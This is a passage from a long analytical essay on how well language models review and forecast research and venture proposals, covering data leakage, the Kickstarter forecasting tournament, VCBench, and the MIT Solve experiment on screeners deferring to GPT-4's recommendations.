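The model never flagged a problem when the researchers removed the explanations of acronyms. LLMs are good at inferring an unfamiliar term from its context, which helps them read a proposal but makes them poor at detecting when other readers will struggle. The result for competency is more worrying, because many projects could survive a few unexplained acronyms but not the loss of the people meant to do the work.

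Reviewing section by section caught 28% of the flaws, compared with 15% for a single reading and 14% for the five characters. Its scores were also steadier, with about half of their variation reflecting real differences between versions of the proposals, compared with 14% for the single reading and 11% for the characters. Five characters played by one model evidently lack the independence that makes a panel of five people useful.

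The section-by-section reviewer was also harsher, by about 1.2 points on the six-point scale. A reviewer that complains about everything will catch more flaws, so a full assessment should also count how often a system makes the same complaint about the undamaged proposal. It should also give the damaged versions to human reviewers, to show whether 21% is worse than they would manage.

Perturbation tests also cover only part of a reviewer's job. Researchers can inflate a proposal's budget or remove a key colleague from it, but they can't make a promising idea unpromising in a way that everyone would accept. The tests therefore show more about how well a model finds errors than about how well it chooses between sound proposals.

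### The limits of agreement as evidence

Disagreement among reviewers limits how closely any judge can match one of them, just as it limits their own accuracy. For the British reviewers this limit is the square root of 0.24, about 0.49, so Gemma's correlation of 0.19 was well below it. The three people who rated global novelty agreed so little that no judge could be expected to correlate more than about 0.58 with their average, and the LLM came close to that limit at 0.50.

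A model can agree with experts more than they agree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts preferred the same report 58% of the time, while an LLM judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of choosing the report that most experts would prefer. Two experts will then agree in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of cases, and a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with each expert 70% of the time. The LLM's 68% is close to that limit, although with so few pairs its true rate could be between 54% and 80%. This suggests that the model reflects the consensus with less noise than a single expert does, but it doesn't show that the consensus is right.

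When a model and an expert disagree, the model may be right. If their ratings are related only because both partly track the outcome, the correlation between them is the product of their accuracies. In the Kickstarter tournament, the best model had an accuracy of 0.74 and the best investor 0.45, which would give a correlation of only 0.33. A researcher who judged the model by its agreement with that investor would have thought it mediocre. But a model whose ratings were unrelated to the outcome could also reach 0.33 by reflecting some of the investor's tastes, so the correlation alone isn't enough to tell the two models apart.

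Some of those shared tastes may be biases, such as the ones Wennerås and Wold reported in the Swedish fellowships. The researchers who later gave the fellowship applications to LLMs removed personal information first, so some of the disagreement between the LLMs and the reviewers may reflect biases that the models could not copy. A model trained to match the old scores with the names left in might have agreed with the reviewers more closely by learning to give women lower scores.

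## Whether language models predict which proposals succeed

When an LLM and an expert disagree about a proposal, only the outcome can show which was right. Testing models against outcomes is difficult because of data leakage, which occurs when a model's training data already contains the answers. If a model trained on text up to 2026 picks Google from a list of 1999 start-ups, its choice reflects training data about Google's later success rather than a prediction.

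### Keeping the answers out of the test

Removing names from a founder's career history is not enough to hide who the founder is. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model, using web search, identified a biotechnology founder in under two minutes from a career history that named neither the founder nor any employer.

Leakage can greatly raise scores. Chen and colleagues asked o3 which founders would build very valuable companies. It identified 20.6% of the successful founders when the researchers hid only the founders' names in the profiles, and 7.0% when they also hid employers, universities and dates. Those details may also have helped o3 make legitimate predictions, but Chen and colleagues suspect that leakage explains more of the drop.

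Another defence is to use a model whose training ended before the outcomes occurred. *The Gaining Paths to Investment Success* (2025), a study of venture investments, gives its main results for GPT-3.5, even though newer models did better, because the newer models' training data might have included the outcomes. The drawback is that this tests an obsolete model. Restricting the material a model receives during the test doesn't help much. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model given only papers from before a certain date may still draw on later ones from its training data.

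The safest method is to record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. This also prevents researchers from rewording their instructions until a model gets the answers right.

### The Kickstarter tournament

Csaszar and colleagues used this method for their Kickstarter tournament. The 30 campaigns were all American, had goals of at least $10,000 and launched after every model's training ended. GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into about 500 words on the product, the team and the risks, leaving out names, pictures and the amount pledged so far. Models and people worked from these summaries between 31 October and 2 November 2025, and the researchers posted the forecasts in a public archive before they knew the results.

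Each of 19 models compared every pair of campaigns twice, once in each order, for 870 comparisons per model. A campaign's rank depended on how many comparisons it won. The 346 managers made three comparisons each, so most of the 870 comparisons in their pooled ranking rest on one manager's opinion. The three investors were current or recent business-school students who had worked in fields such as venture capital and investment banking. They sorted all 30 summaries on paper, on camera and without any technology.

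| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini (OpenAI) | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

The best investor ranked about 60% of pairs correctly according to the paper's introduction, but 67% according to its results section. The 67% figure is closer to what one would expect from a correlation of 0.45.

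Gemini, the best model, led the best investor by 0.29, but this lead is uncertain because it comes from only 30 campaigns. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time (p = 0.063), which is above the usual 5% threshold. Luck also probably inflated Gemini's result more than the investor's, because Gemini was the best of 19 models and the investor was the best of only three. The evidence for Gemini's lead over the managers' pooled ranking is much stronger (p = 0.001).

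The models also varied widely in how well they forecast. Their average correlation was 0.51, only slightly above the best investor's. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the leading models of the time, ranked near the bottom, and the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 beat the largest. Models that did well on a test of expert-level reasoning tended to forecast better, while scores on a test of broad knowledge were almost unrelated to forecasting performance. With only 19 models, these patterns are weak evidence about how to choose one.

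Twelve forecasters, all models except the managers, scored more than 83% on value capture, and no other forecaster scored more than about half. Two campaigns raised most of the money, and a top five that included only one of them could capture at most 66%. The managers' list included both and the best investor's included one, so the managers' lead over that investor (85% to 50%) depends largely on a single campaign.

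Using summaries made the tournament fair but limited what it could test. The task was much like that of a funder who decides from a written file, but less like that of an investor who would normally meet the founders, handle the prototype and ring a former colleague. The tournament can't show how much those steps would have helped. Funds raised on Kickstarter also measure how many people wanted the product enough to pay in advance, not whether it succeeded later. A campaign can raise a lot of money and then fail to deliver, or raise little and later become a good business.

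### A one-line rule, and a second round

Some of the models' success could have come simply from ranking hardware above software. Kickstarter listed 17 of the 30 campaigns as apps, software or websites, and the other 13 were mostly gadgets and other hardware. In pairs with one campaign from each group, the hardware raised more 87% of the time. Ranking all the hardware above all the software, in random order within each group, would give an expected rank correlation of about 0.54, which is higher than the best investor's and slightly higher than the average model's.

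The rule is easy to find in hindsight, but it also held in a second round that Csaszar and colleagues ran with 26 new campaigns. In that round, hardware won 83% of the mixed pairs, and the rule's expected correlation was about 0.50. The best models beat the rule in both rounds, so they must have picked up on more than the rule captures. But their lead over the rule is much smaller than their lead over the people. The investors may have done badly partly because they didn't know what Kickstarter's customers buy, which they could have learned from a short briefing.

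The second round is also the fairest measure of the first round's winners. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and GPT-5 Mini from 0.71 to 0.49. The highest second-round figure reported was about 0.69, for GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting. Some of the fall was due to a harder task, since 31% of the new campaigns raised less than $100, compared with 20% in the first round, and campaigns that all raised next to nothing are difficult to rank. The models ranked in a moderately similar order in the two rounds (a correlation of 0.54). No people took part in the second round, so it supports the claim that some models can forecast fundraising but provides no evidence on whether they do it better than investors.

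### The augmentation trap

Averaging the best investor's forecasts with Gemini's gave a less accurate ranking than Gemini's alone. Csaszar and colleagues therefore warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding a person as a final filter can make decisions worse if the model is already much more accurate than people at a well-defined task and both have the same information. They suggest that, in such cases, people are more useful framing the question and gathering information before the evaluation, and acting on the forecast after it.

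This is a good argument against assuming that a human check always helps, but the experiment didn't test one. Nobody saw Gemini's ranking and chose when to overrule it, which is a different task studied in other experiments. The researchers combined two finished sets of forecasts with equal weight, and under the formula for combining judges, a much weaker judge should get much less than equal weight.

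The trap also depends on the organisation knowing which judge is better. On 2 November 2025 nobody knew that Gemini would come first and the Claude models near the bottom. If a funder had picked a typical model, with an accuracy of 0.51, and the best investor's forecasts had a correlation of 0.4 with the model's, averaging the two sets of forecasts would have given an accuracy of about 0.57, better than either alone. With the weakest investor instead, the result would have been about 0.33. This is a reason to test the accuracy of each judge, whether model or person, before combining their forecasts.

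Csaszar and colleagues accept that the trap may not apply where people have richer information, where results take longer, or where the outcome depends on what the evaluator does next, as when a company buys another firm and then has to run it. Most research and venture funding has at least one of these features.

### Founders' careers

VCBench is a much larger test, but it covers founders rather than their ideas. Chen and colleagues assembled 9,000 anonymised profiles of American founders, most of whom had started their companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, previous jobs, earlier company sales and industry. A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on the stock market at a value above that. A founder counts as unsuccessful if the company raised between $100,000 and $4 million and had no sale,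 listing or substantial further funding within eight years. These definitions seem to leave out companies in between, such as one sold for $100 million, which would make the two groups easier to tell apart.

The benchmark measures precision, the share of a model's picks that succeed, and recall, the share of successful founders that the model picks. GPT-4o had a precision of 29.1% and a recall of 16.2%, which gave it the best score on F0.5, a combination of the two that favours precision. DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 59.1% but a recall of only 3.0%.

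These figures depend on how many founders each model picked, as well as how well it chose them. DeepSeek-V3 picked about 40 of the 9,000 founders, GPT-4o about 450, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 4,400. A funder with a fixed number of places would need to know how the models compare when they all pick the same number, which the published scores don't show.

Chen and colleagues also compared the models with venture firms, adjusting for the higher success rate in VCBench, where 9% of founders succeed, compared with about 1.9% among real start-ups at the same stage. By the same definition, 3.2% of the companies that Y Combinator, a start-up programme, backs at this stage succeed, as do 5.6% of those backed by leading venture firms. Chen and colleagues multiplied the investors' rates by 9/1.9. This method can't be right in general, because it would give a firm with a real precision of 25% an adjusted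 precision of 118%.

The correct adjustment uses odds. A judge's picks have better odds of success than the whole pool by some factor, and that factor stays the same when the pool's success rate rises, if the judge still accepts the same share of good founders and the same share of bad ones. For leading venture firms, the factor is (5.6/94.4) / (1.9/98.1), or about 3.1. In a pool where 9% succeed, the odds are 9/91, and multiplying them by 3.1 gives odds of about 0.3, which is a precision of about 23%.

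| Judge | Precision if 1.9% succeed | Precision if 9% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.9% | 9% |
| Y Combinator | 3.2% | 14% |
| Leading venture firms | 5.6% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 29% |

The proportional method would have put leading firms at about 27%, so correcting it makes GPT-4o's lead slightly larger.

The more serious problem is that the human figures come from a different task, because no investor read these profiles. The venture firms' figures come from their real investments, which they chose from the founders who approached them and accepted their money. The firms also knew about the product and the market, and their backing may have helped the companies succeed. Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this and warn that the comparison may misrepresent the real gap. VCBench shows that an LLM can extract some useful information from a founder's career, but not that it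 would choose better than a venture firm.

Some leakage may also remain. After full anonymisation, a DeepSeek model without web access could still name 1.3% of a sample of successful founders. That hardly matters for GPT-4o, which correctly picked 16.2% of successful founders. But if DeepSeek-V3 recognised founders at the same 1.3% rate, recognition could account for more than 40% of its few correct picks. Anonymisation also can't remove general hindsight, such as knowing which industries did well in the 2010s.

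Later scores on VCBench have not clearly favoured LLMs. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) reports that an LLM reading the profiles had an F0.5 of 0.13 in a validation sample. A single rule, based on whether the founder had already sold a company or taken one public, scored 0.29. A statistical model with 28 features scored 0.30, and adding features supplied by an LLM didn't improve it. On 4,500 founders whose outcomes the organisers had kept private, the statistical model's precision was 32.8% and its F0.5 was 0.28.

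*From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested screening rules that GPT-5.2 wrote as computer code, such as "attended a top-50 university and has sold a company". The team fitted a simple model to the rules that passed a statistical check. Anyone can read such rules and apply them the same way every time. The model's precision was 37.5%, against 30.0% for GPT-4o on the same founders, although its F0.5 was slightly lower (25.0% against 25.7%). But the team chose the rules using the outcomes of all 4,500 founders, including those on whom they then tested the model. This is another form of leakage, and it probably made the rules look better than they would on new founders.

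*PHBench* (2026) tests how well models predict which start-ups that launched products on the website Product Hunt later raised a Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture funding. Only 0.76% of those in the final test did. Of the 50 launches that a trained statistical model rated highest, five were followed by a Series A, while 50 picked at random would include fewer than one on average. Three Gemini models scored below the statistical model, but they were given only anonymised numbers, so they could not use their knowledge of products and markets.

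### Which research idea works better

In some kinds of AI research, ideas are scored on standard tests, so researchers can check large numbers of forecasts about them. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and tested whether a language model could tell which had done better. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 (trained it further) on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea was newer than the model's training data.

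Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 specialists in language processing for a harder set of 45 pairs. Five specialists judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the model. Chance could plausibly explain this difference. Counting only the specialist who turned out to be best on each topic raised the human figure to 60.0%, but nobody could have known in advance whom to pick.

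In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a given test. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 others. The fine-tuned model was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning.

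Both studies showed the model each pair of ideas twice, in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the better idea both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. GPT-5's 61.1% is far above that, and so is the untuned GPT-4.1's roughly 52%, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better than guessing. The specialists judged each pair only once, so random guessing would have scored 50% for them.

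The 77.1% probably overstates how well the small model would forecast new research. Mule and colleagues deliberately drew the training and test ideas from the same years, so the model could learn which families of methods worked best in that period, information nobody had when the ideas were new. In a stricter test, which used results from 2024 onwards in other fields such as speech synthesis and chemistry, the same model scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%. This test included near-ties, which are harder for any judge, but the model also lost its advantage over GPT-5.

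Selective labels affect both collections, because ideas that fail outright seldom reach a conference paper or a leaderboard. Wen and colleagues partly avoided this by testing their model on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study. The model scored 63.6% and could not have had access to the results. This score is the better guide to its performance on new proposals, although the sample is small.

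### Tests with the models of late 2026

The Kickstarter and VCBench results are for models from 2025 or earlier. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models on 288 ideas for improving machine-learning programs. LLMs wrote and carried out the ideas, so the results were new and no model could have memorised them. Each model received the existing program, its score, the idea and the proposed code, then predicted the new score.

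Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with predictions that correlated with the results at about 0.70. It correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Every model underestimated the largest changes, which is a drawback for a funder looking for rare big successes. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. GPT-6 Astra's predictions explained 81% of the variation in results on one task and 2% on another, so a model's accuracy on one kind of proposal may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

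These figures probably overstate how well the models would judge real proposals. The team asked for equal numbers of ideas meant to improve the score and ideas meant to worsen it, whereas real applicants are all trying to succeed. The tasks were also old public competitions, and the models' training data probably included discussion of what works on them. No people made forecasts, so the study can't show whether an experienced engineer would have done better.

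*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the closest test for social programmes. Economists often register a detailed plan before running a trial, which resembles the methods section of a proposal. Vivalt gave these plans to LLMs without web access and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The measured effects came from papers first released after the models' training ended, according to the dates that companies report. The models' own output also indicated no recall of results from the papers in the sample.

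GPT-6 Astra answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome being measured, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers. Its average squared error was about 39% lower than that benchmark's and 47% lower than if it had always predicted no effect. The model also gave a range with each forecast, and these ranges tended to be wider for results that were harder to predict.

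A few papers with surprising results caused much of the error. No human experts answered the same questions, and all the trials had received funding and resulted in a paper. A funder choosing between programmes could still use such forecasts as a starting point, particularly where nobody has run a similar trial.

Research funders should be more careful, because a predictable result is not necessarily valuable. Vivalt asks what economics gains from studies whose results a model can already forecast, and whether researchers should be more ambitious. A funder that favoured the projects most likely to turn out as planned could pay to confirm what everyone expected. The width of a model's forecast range might be more useful than the forecast itself, since it can help identify trials that would teach people something.

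### Proposals without a test

There appears to be no published test of whether an LLM's scores for ordinary research grant applications predict what the research later produced. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* suggests that few researchers have studied LLM scoring of proposals at all, partly because funders usually keep reviewers' scores and unsuccessful applications confidential. It cites a 2022 study of proposals to Fermilab, an American physics laboratory, in which older machine-learning methods predicted several project outcomes well, but that study didn't compare the predictions with experts' scores.

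There is also no good test for companies' internal research projects, for basic science that takes decades to pay off, or for ventures judged on the full business plan and their eventual success. None of these tests reports accuracy separately for the most novel ideas, where sceptics expect models to fail.

Faster measures can fill part of the gap for ventures. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) proposes ranking the roughly 200 start-ups in each Y Combinator group and checking the ranking about three months later, when the start-ups present to investors. In the first group, a count of each start-up's Google mentions before the application deadline was enough to find six of the 11 with the strongest reported sales or usage. Benhenda has not yet scored any LLM this way. The main measure of success also uses Google mentions for most of the start-ups, so it partly rewards those that were already well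 known.

Better data can't remove the delay in learning whether a grant succeeded. If a funder recorded a model's forecasts today and waited five years for results, the model would be long out of date by the time anyone knew how accurate it had been. The test would still show whether the funder's reviewers could predict outcomes, which kinds of proposal are predictable, and whether the model identified good applications that the reviewers marked down. To start, the funder would only need to store the model's and the reviewers' scores for every application, including the rejected ones.

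## What people do when they see the AI's recommendation

In the Kickstarter tournament, people and models made their forecasts separately. Seeing a model's verdict before deciding can change a reviewer's opinion. Lane and colleagues measured how much this happens in their 2024 field experiment with MIT Solve. The experiment used real proposals and included the organisation's own staff.

### The MIT Solve experiment

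The researchers picked 48 proposals at random from the 531 submitted to a challenge on access to health care. They had GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, check each proposal against MIT Solve's five screening criteria. For each criterion, they gave GPT-4 an example from the previous year that had passed and one that had failed. GPT-4 then wrote about 200 words of reasons and estimated how likely the new proposal was to meet the criterion. A proposal passed only if GPT-4 estimated at least a 75% chance of meeting each of the five.

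GPT-4 passed 20 of the 48 proposals (42%). It failed 11 on objective criteria, such as whether a prototype existed, and 17 on subjective ones (completeness or overall quality). This strictness was largely the researchers' choice. They set the threshold at 75% because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions, and they told the model to pass only proposals that clearly met the criterion.

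The 228 screeners were 72 experts, drawn from MIT Solve's staff, reviewers and affiliates, and 156 community screeners, mostly business undergraduates. Each judged between 10 and 30 proposals under two of three conditions, in random order:

- no recommendation;
- a bare verdict, showing whether GPT-4 passed or failed the proposal on each criterion;
- the same verdict with GPT-4's written reasons.

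A timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal. The screeners made 3,002 decisions in all, and the table shows how often they passed proposals.

| GPT-4's verdict | Proposals | No recommendation | Bare verdict | Verdict with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on objective criteria | 11 | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail on subjective criteria | 17 | 76% | 56% | 44% |
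| All proposals | 48 | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Screeners moved towards GPT-4's recommendations, whether it favoured passing or rejecting a proposal. Without seeing its verdicts, they agreed with it on 54% of decisions, compared with about 46% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw only its verdicts and 75% when they also saw its reasons. The overall pass rate fell because GPT-4 was stricter than the screeners, so a model with a more lenient threshold would probably have made them more lenient.

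Giving reasons had an extra effect only when GPT-4 failed a proposal on subjective grounds. A verdict alone made screeners 20 percentage points more likely to fail these proposals, and a verdict with reasons made them 32 points more likely (p = 0.006 for the difference). If GPT-4's reason is that a proposal has no prototype, a screener can look for one in the file. Screeners can't check in the same way whether a proposal is good enough, so a persuasive explanation may be enough to convince them. Lane and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produces both the verdict and the reasons by predicting text, so the reasons are at best a plausible justification, not a record of how it reached the verdict.

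The timer may have increased the effect. Five sets of reasons come to about 1,000 words, which would take most people around four minutes to read. Yet screeners who saw reasons took no longer to decide than the others, so any time they spent on the reasons left less for the proposal. Reviewers with an hour for each proposal might defer less.

MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal separately, and they discuss it only if they disagree. Showing both of them the same advice would weaken this safeguard. If every proposal that GPT-4 failed on subjective grounds had the same chance of passing, and the two screeners decided independently, both would reject such a proposal about 6% of the time with no recommendation, 19% with a verdict alone and 31% with a verdict and reasons.

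Experts and community screeners responded to the advice in much the same way, except when GPT-4 passed a proposal. In those cases, seeing reasons made community screeners about 16 points more likely to pass it, but experts only 3 points more likely. However, the study counted anyone affiliated with MIT Solve as an expert, whether or not they knew about health care. Subject knowledge seems to help in medicine. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors.

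Lane and colleagues also counted mouse clicks as a measure of engagement. They concluded that screeners who engaged more closely with GPT-4's objective rejections were more likely to overrule them, especially if they saw reasons. Their estimates don't quite show this. Among screeners who saw reasons, those who clicked more passed slightly fewer of these proposals than those who clicked less. They differed less from unaided screeners only because unaided screeners who clicked a lot were particularly harsh. The researchers suggest that some people have "AI interaction expertise", a skill in questioning AI that is separate from knowledge of the subject, but these results are weak evidence for it.

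### Whether the advice improved the choices

In a separate exercise, MIT Solve's judges rated the 48 proposals on four qualities. The table shows how much higher the judges rated the proposals that screeners passed than those they failed. This gap is a better measure than the average rating of the passed proposals, which tends to rise when screeners pass fewer.

| Judges' rating | No recommendation | Bare verdict | Verdict with reasons |
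|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice seem to have helped screeners identify the proposals that the judges preferred. Lane and colleagues say that screeners who saw only the AI's verdict chose better than those who also saw its reasons, but the differences are small, and on feasibility the group with reasons did slightly better. It is safer to conclude that reasons made screeners more likely to follow the AI's advice without detectably improving their choices. The advantage over unaided screeners is also less certain than it looks, because the analysis appears to treat the 3,002 decisions as independent when they concern only 48 proposals. The judges' ratings are opinions, so these results do not show which proposals went on to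 succeed.

Two publications interpreted the same experiment differently. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* described verdicts with reasons as particularly effective because screeners followed them more often. But following a verdict helps only if it is right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, treated the extra compliance as a problem and warned that reasons might lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional proposals that have high potential.

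Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that the newest version of the research compares screeners' decisions with those of four experts. Seeing only the AI's verdict brought screeners closer to the experts, but seeing the verdict with reasons did not. When given reasons, screeners let through fewer weak proposals but rejected substantially more good ones. Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026) reports that the researchers blame a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI. The harm outweighs the benefit at triage, where rejecting a good proposal is a worse mistake than letting a weak one through.

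Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, reports in ESSEC Knowledge's *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox* that when GPT-4 wrongly rejected a proposal that experts rated highly, screeners overruled it 80% of the time if they saw only the verdict, but 40% of the time if they also saw reasons. These figures probably rest on very few proposals. Across all 17 subjective rejections, reasons reduced overruling by only about 12 percentage points. If all the mistakes were among those 17, and reasons didn't make screeners more likely to overrule the correct rejections, there were at most about five mistakes.

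GPT-4 is also now an old model. Deferring to a more accurate model would do less harm, so the size of these effects in 2024 isn't a good guide to how much screeners would lose or gain by following a model from late 2026. Fluent reasons may well still persuade screeners, since newer models write at least as convincingly.

### People and AI together in other tasks

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Martech Zone, a marketing site, gives the gap as 0.23 standard deviations, though it wrongly says the combination did worse than either alone. People with AI usually did better than people without it, as Design Meets AI's *The Human-AI Collaboration Paradox* explains.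 For example, if people score 60 on a test, AI scores 80 and the two together score 75, the combination does better than people alone but worse than AI alone.

Combining people with AI tended to worsen results on decisions and improve them on tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better, probably because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) gives the example of detecting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time and people made the results worse by taking the final decision.

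Judging proposals is a decision task, which is a reason to expect reviewers who use a model to do worse than the better of the two alone. But a funder rarely knows which of the two is better, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues could look this up in each experiment's results. The experiments also date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few can have involved modern language models.

The MIT Solve experiment is consistent with this pattern but tests only half of it. Screeners with AI advice chose better than screeners without it, as measured by the judges' ratings. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry also mentions evaluations by AI alone, but the working paper doesn't include the judges' ratings of the 20 proposals that GPT-4 passed, so it's unclear from the paper whether MIT Solve would have done better by accepting GPT-4's decisions without any screeners.

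How people and AI combine their judgements can matter as much as how accurate each is. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooling separate answers from doctors and AI systems beat either group alone because the two made different mistakes. Seeing the AI's answer can remove that benefit. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a study of 60 mammograms, including 14 in which the AI missed the cancer. When the AI missed a cancer, radiologists working without it had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers found) than those using it. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so this result doesn't show whether AI helps overall.

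People can also misread agreement. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes a mathematical model from MIT in which a team does worse because the person doesn't realise that the AI is repeating what they already know. Suppose that half of all proposals succeed, and that a reviewer and an AI read the same summary and each estimate a 70% chance of success. If both estimates rest on the same evidence, the chance is still 70%. If the evidence were independent, the reviewer should raise the estimate to 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. A funder could reduce this error by telling reviewers what the AI has read.

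An LLM can also help by discussing the proposal with the reviewer instead of giving a verdict. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, an experiment published in *Strategy Science*, asked 348 people to predict which of two start-ups would be more successful. Some could use an LLM and some couldn't, and some in each group had limited time. The researchers expected time pressure to narrow people's thinking and LLMs to broaden it. Both changed how people thought about the start-ups, but neither significantly changed how accurate their predictions were.

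People who used the LLM reported more information overload and felt less ownership of their analysis. This matters if the funder expects them to defend their decision to a panel or to an unsuccessful applicant. The study found no significant effect on accuracy. But if each person made one prediction, the margin of error on the difference between those with and without the LLM would be about 10 percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement of five points.

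### Relying on AI too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. It can increase as the machine improves, because checking seems less worthwhile. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested this by having 181 professional recruiters assess 44 CVs with AI help. Recruiters with the better AI put in less effort and were less accurate than those with the worse AI.

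A more accurate AI can make decisions slightly worse if reviewers check it less carefully. If an AI makes 30 mistakes in 100 decisions and reviewers catch half of them, 15 remain. If a better AI makes 20 mistakes but reviewers trust it more and catch only four, 16 remain. A very accurate AI would still lead to fewer mistakes even if nobody checked it, so this problem is likely to be worst for systems that are good enough to trust but still often wrong.

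AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes five experiments that Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI was regularly wrong. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI advice reduced accuracy from 27% to 9%, and "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%.

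The fall in accuracy isn't surprising, since the AI was so often wrong. The fall in "I don't know" answers is more relevant to funders, because reviewers often have to score qualities they can't really assess. A reviewer who would have left a question about market size blank might instead copy the AI's answer, and the panel couldn't tell that nobody had checked it.

In *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, Salvador (2026) reports on an experiment with 440 people. Participants tended to be less confident when advice that appeared to come from AI conflicted with their own judgement, and confidence fell more among those who rejected the advice. If reviewers feel worse after overruling an AI, they may do it less often, even when they are usually right.

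The opposite error is algorithm aversion, preferring human judgement even when an algorithm is more accurate. Unfried's *Overcoming Aversion to AI-Based Recommendation Systems in Innovation* describes a study of people who voted on entries in idea contests and could choose whether to use AI recommendations. They were reluctant at first but used the AI more as they gained experience. Even small fees discouraged them from using it, while bonuses, basic information about how the system worked and stories of other users' success encouraged them. The success stories had the most lasting effect.

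Giving voters some control over the recommendations made no difference, although it has reduced aversion in other settings. Unfried presents greater use of the AI as the goal, and advises companies to be patient and offer social incentives. That is sensible if the AI is better than the voters. Otherwise, success stories could persuade people to rely on a poor tool, especially since those stories would leave out the good ideas it rejected.

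These results don't necessarily contradict the deference at MIT Solve, because the two groups faced different choices. The contest voters decided whether to consult the AI, while many of the MIT Solve screeners saw an AI recommendation without asking for one. People can be reluctant to ask for an AI's opinion but still find it hard to ignore once they see it. Funders may therefore find that evaluators use an optional AI tool too little, but rely too heavily on an AI score placed at the top of every file.

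### Designs that keep reviewers thinking

Adding an explanation is the most common attempt to help people judge AI advice, with mixed results. Ruth Cohen and colleagues found that people caught 16.2% of an AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent written explanation, and 37.5% when it gave only a numerical estimate of how likely it was to be right. But according to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the researchers later revised the paper to report that the differences between the types of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The revised paper also dropped the word "persuasion" and concluded that no single approach always works.

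*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that explanations sometimes help people reject wrong advice. Whether they help may depend on whether the reader can check them. A reviewer who reads "The budget on page 6 doesn't include salaries" knows exactly where to look, unlike one who reads "the proposal lacks a compelling vision". A funder could therefore let the AI give reasons only where it can point to a passage in the proposal. Lane and colleagues suggest that AI should offer direct reasons on objective criteria and more tentative comments, perhaps from several points of view, on subjective ones.

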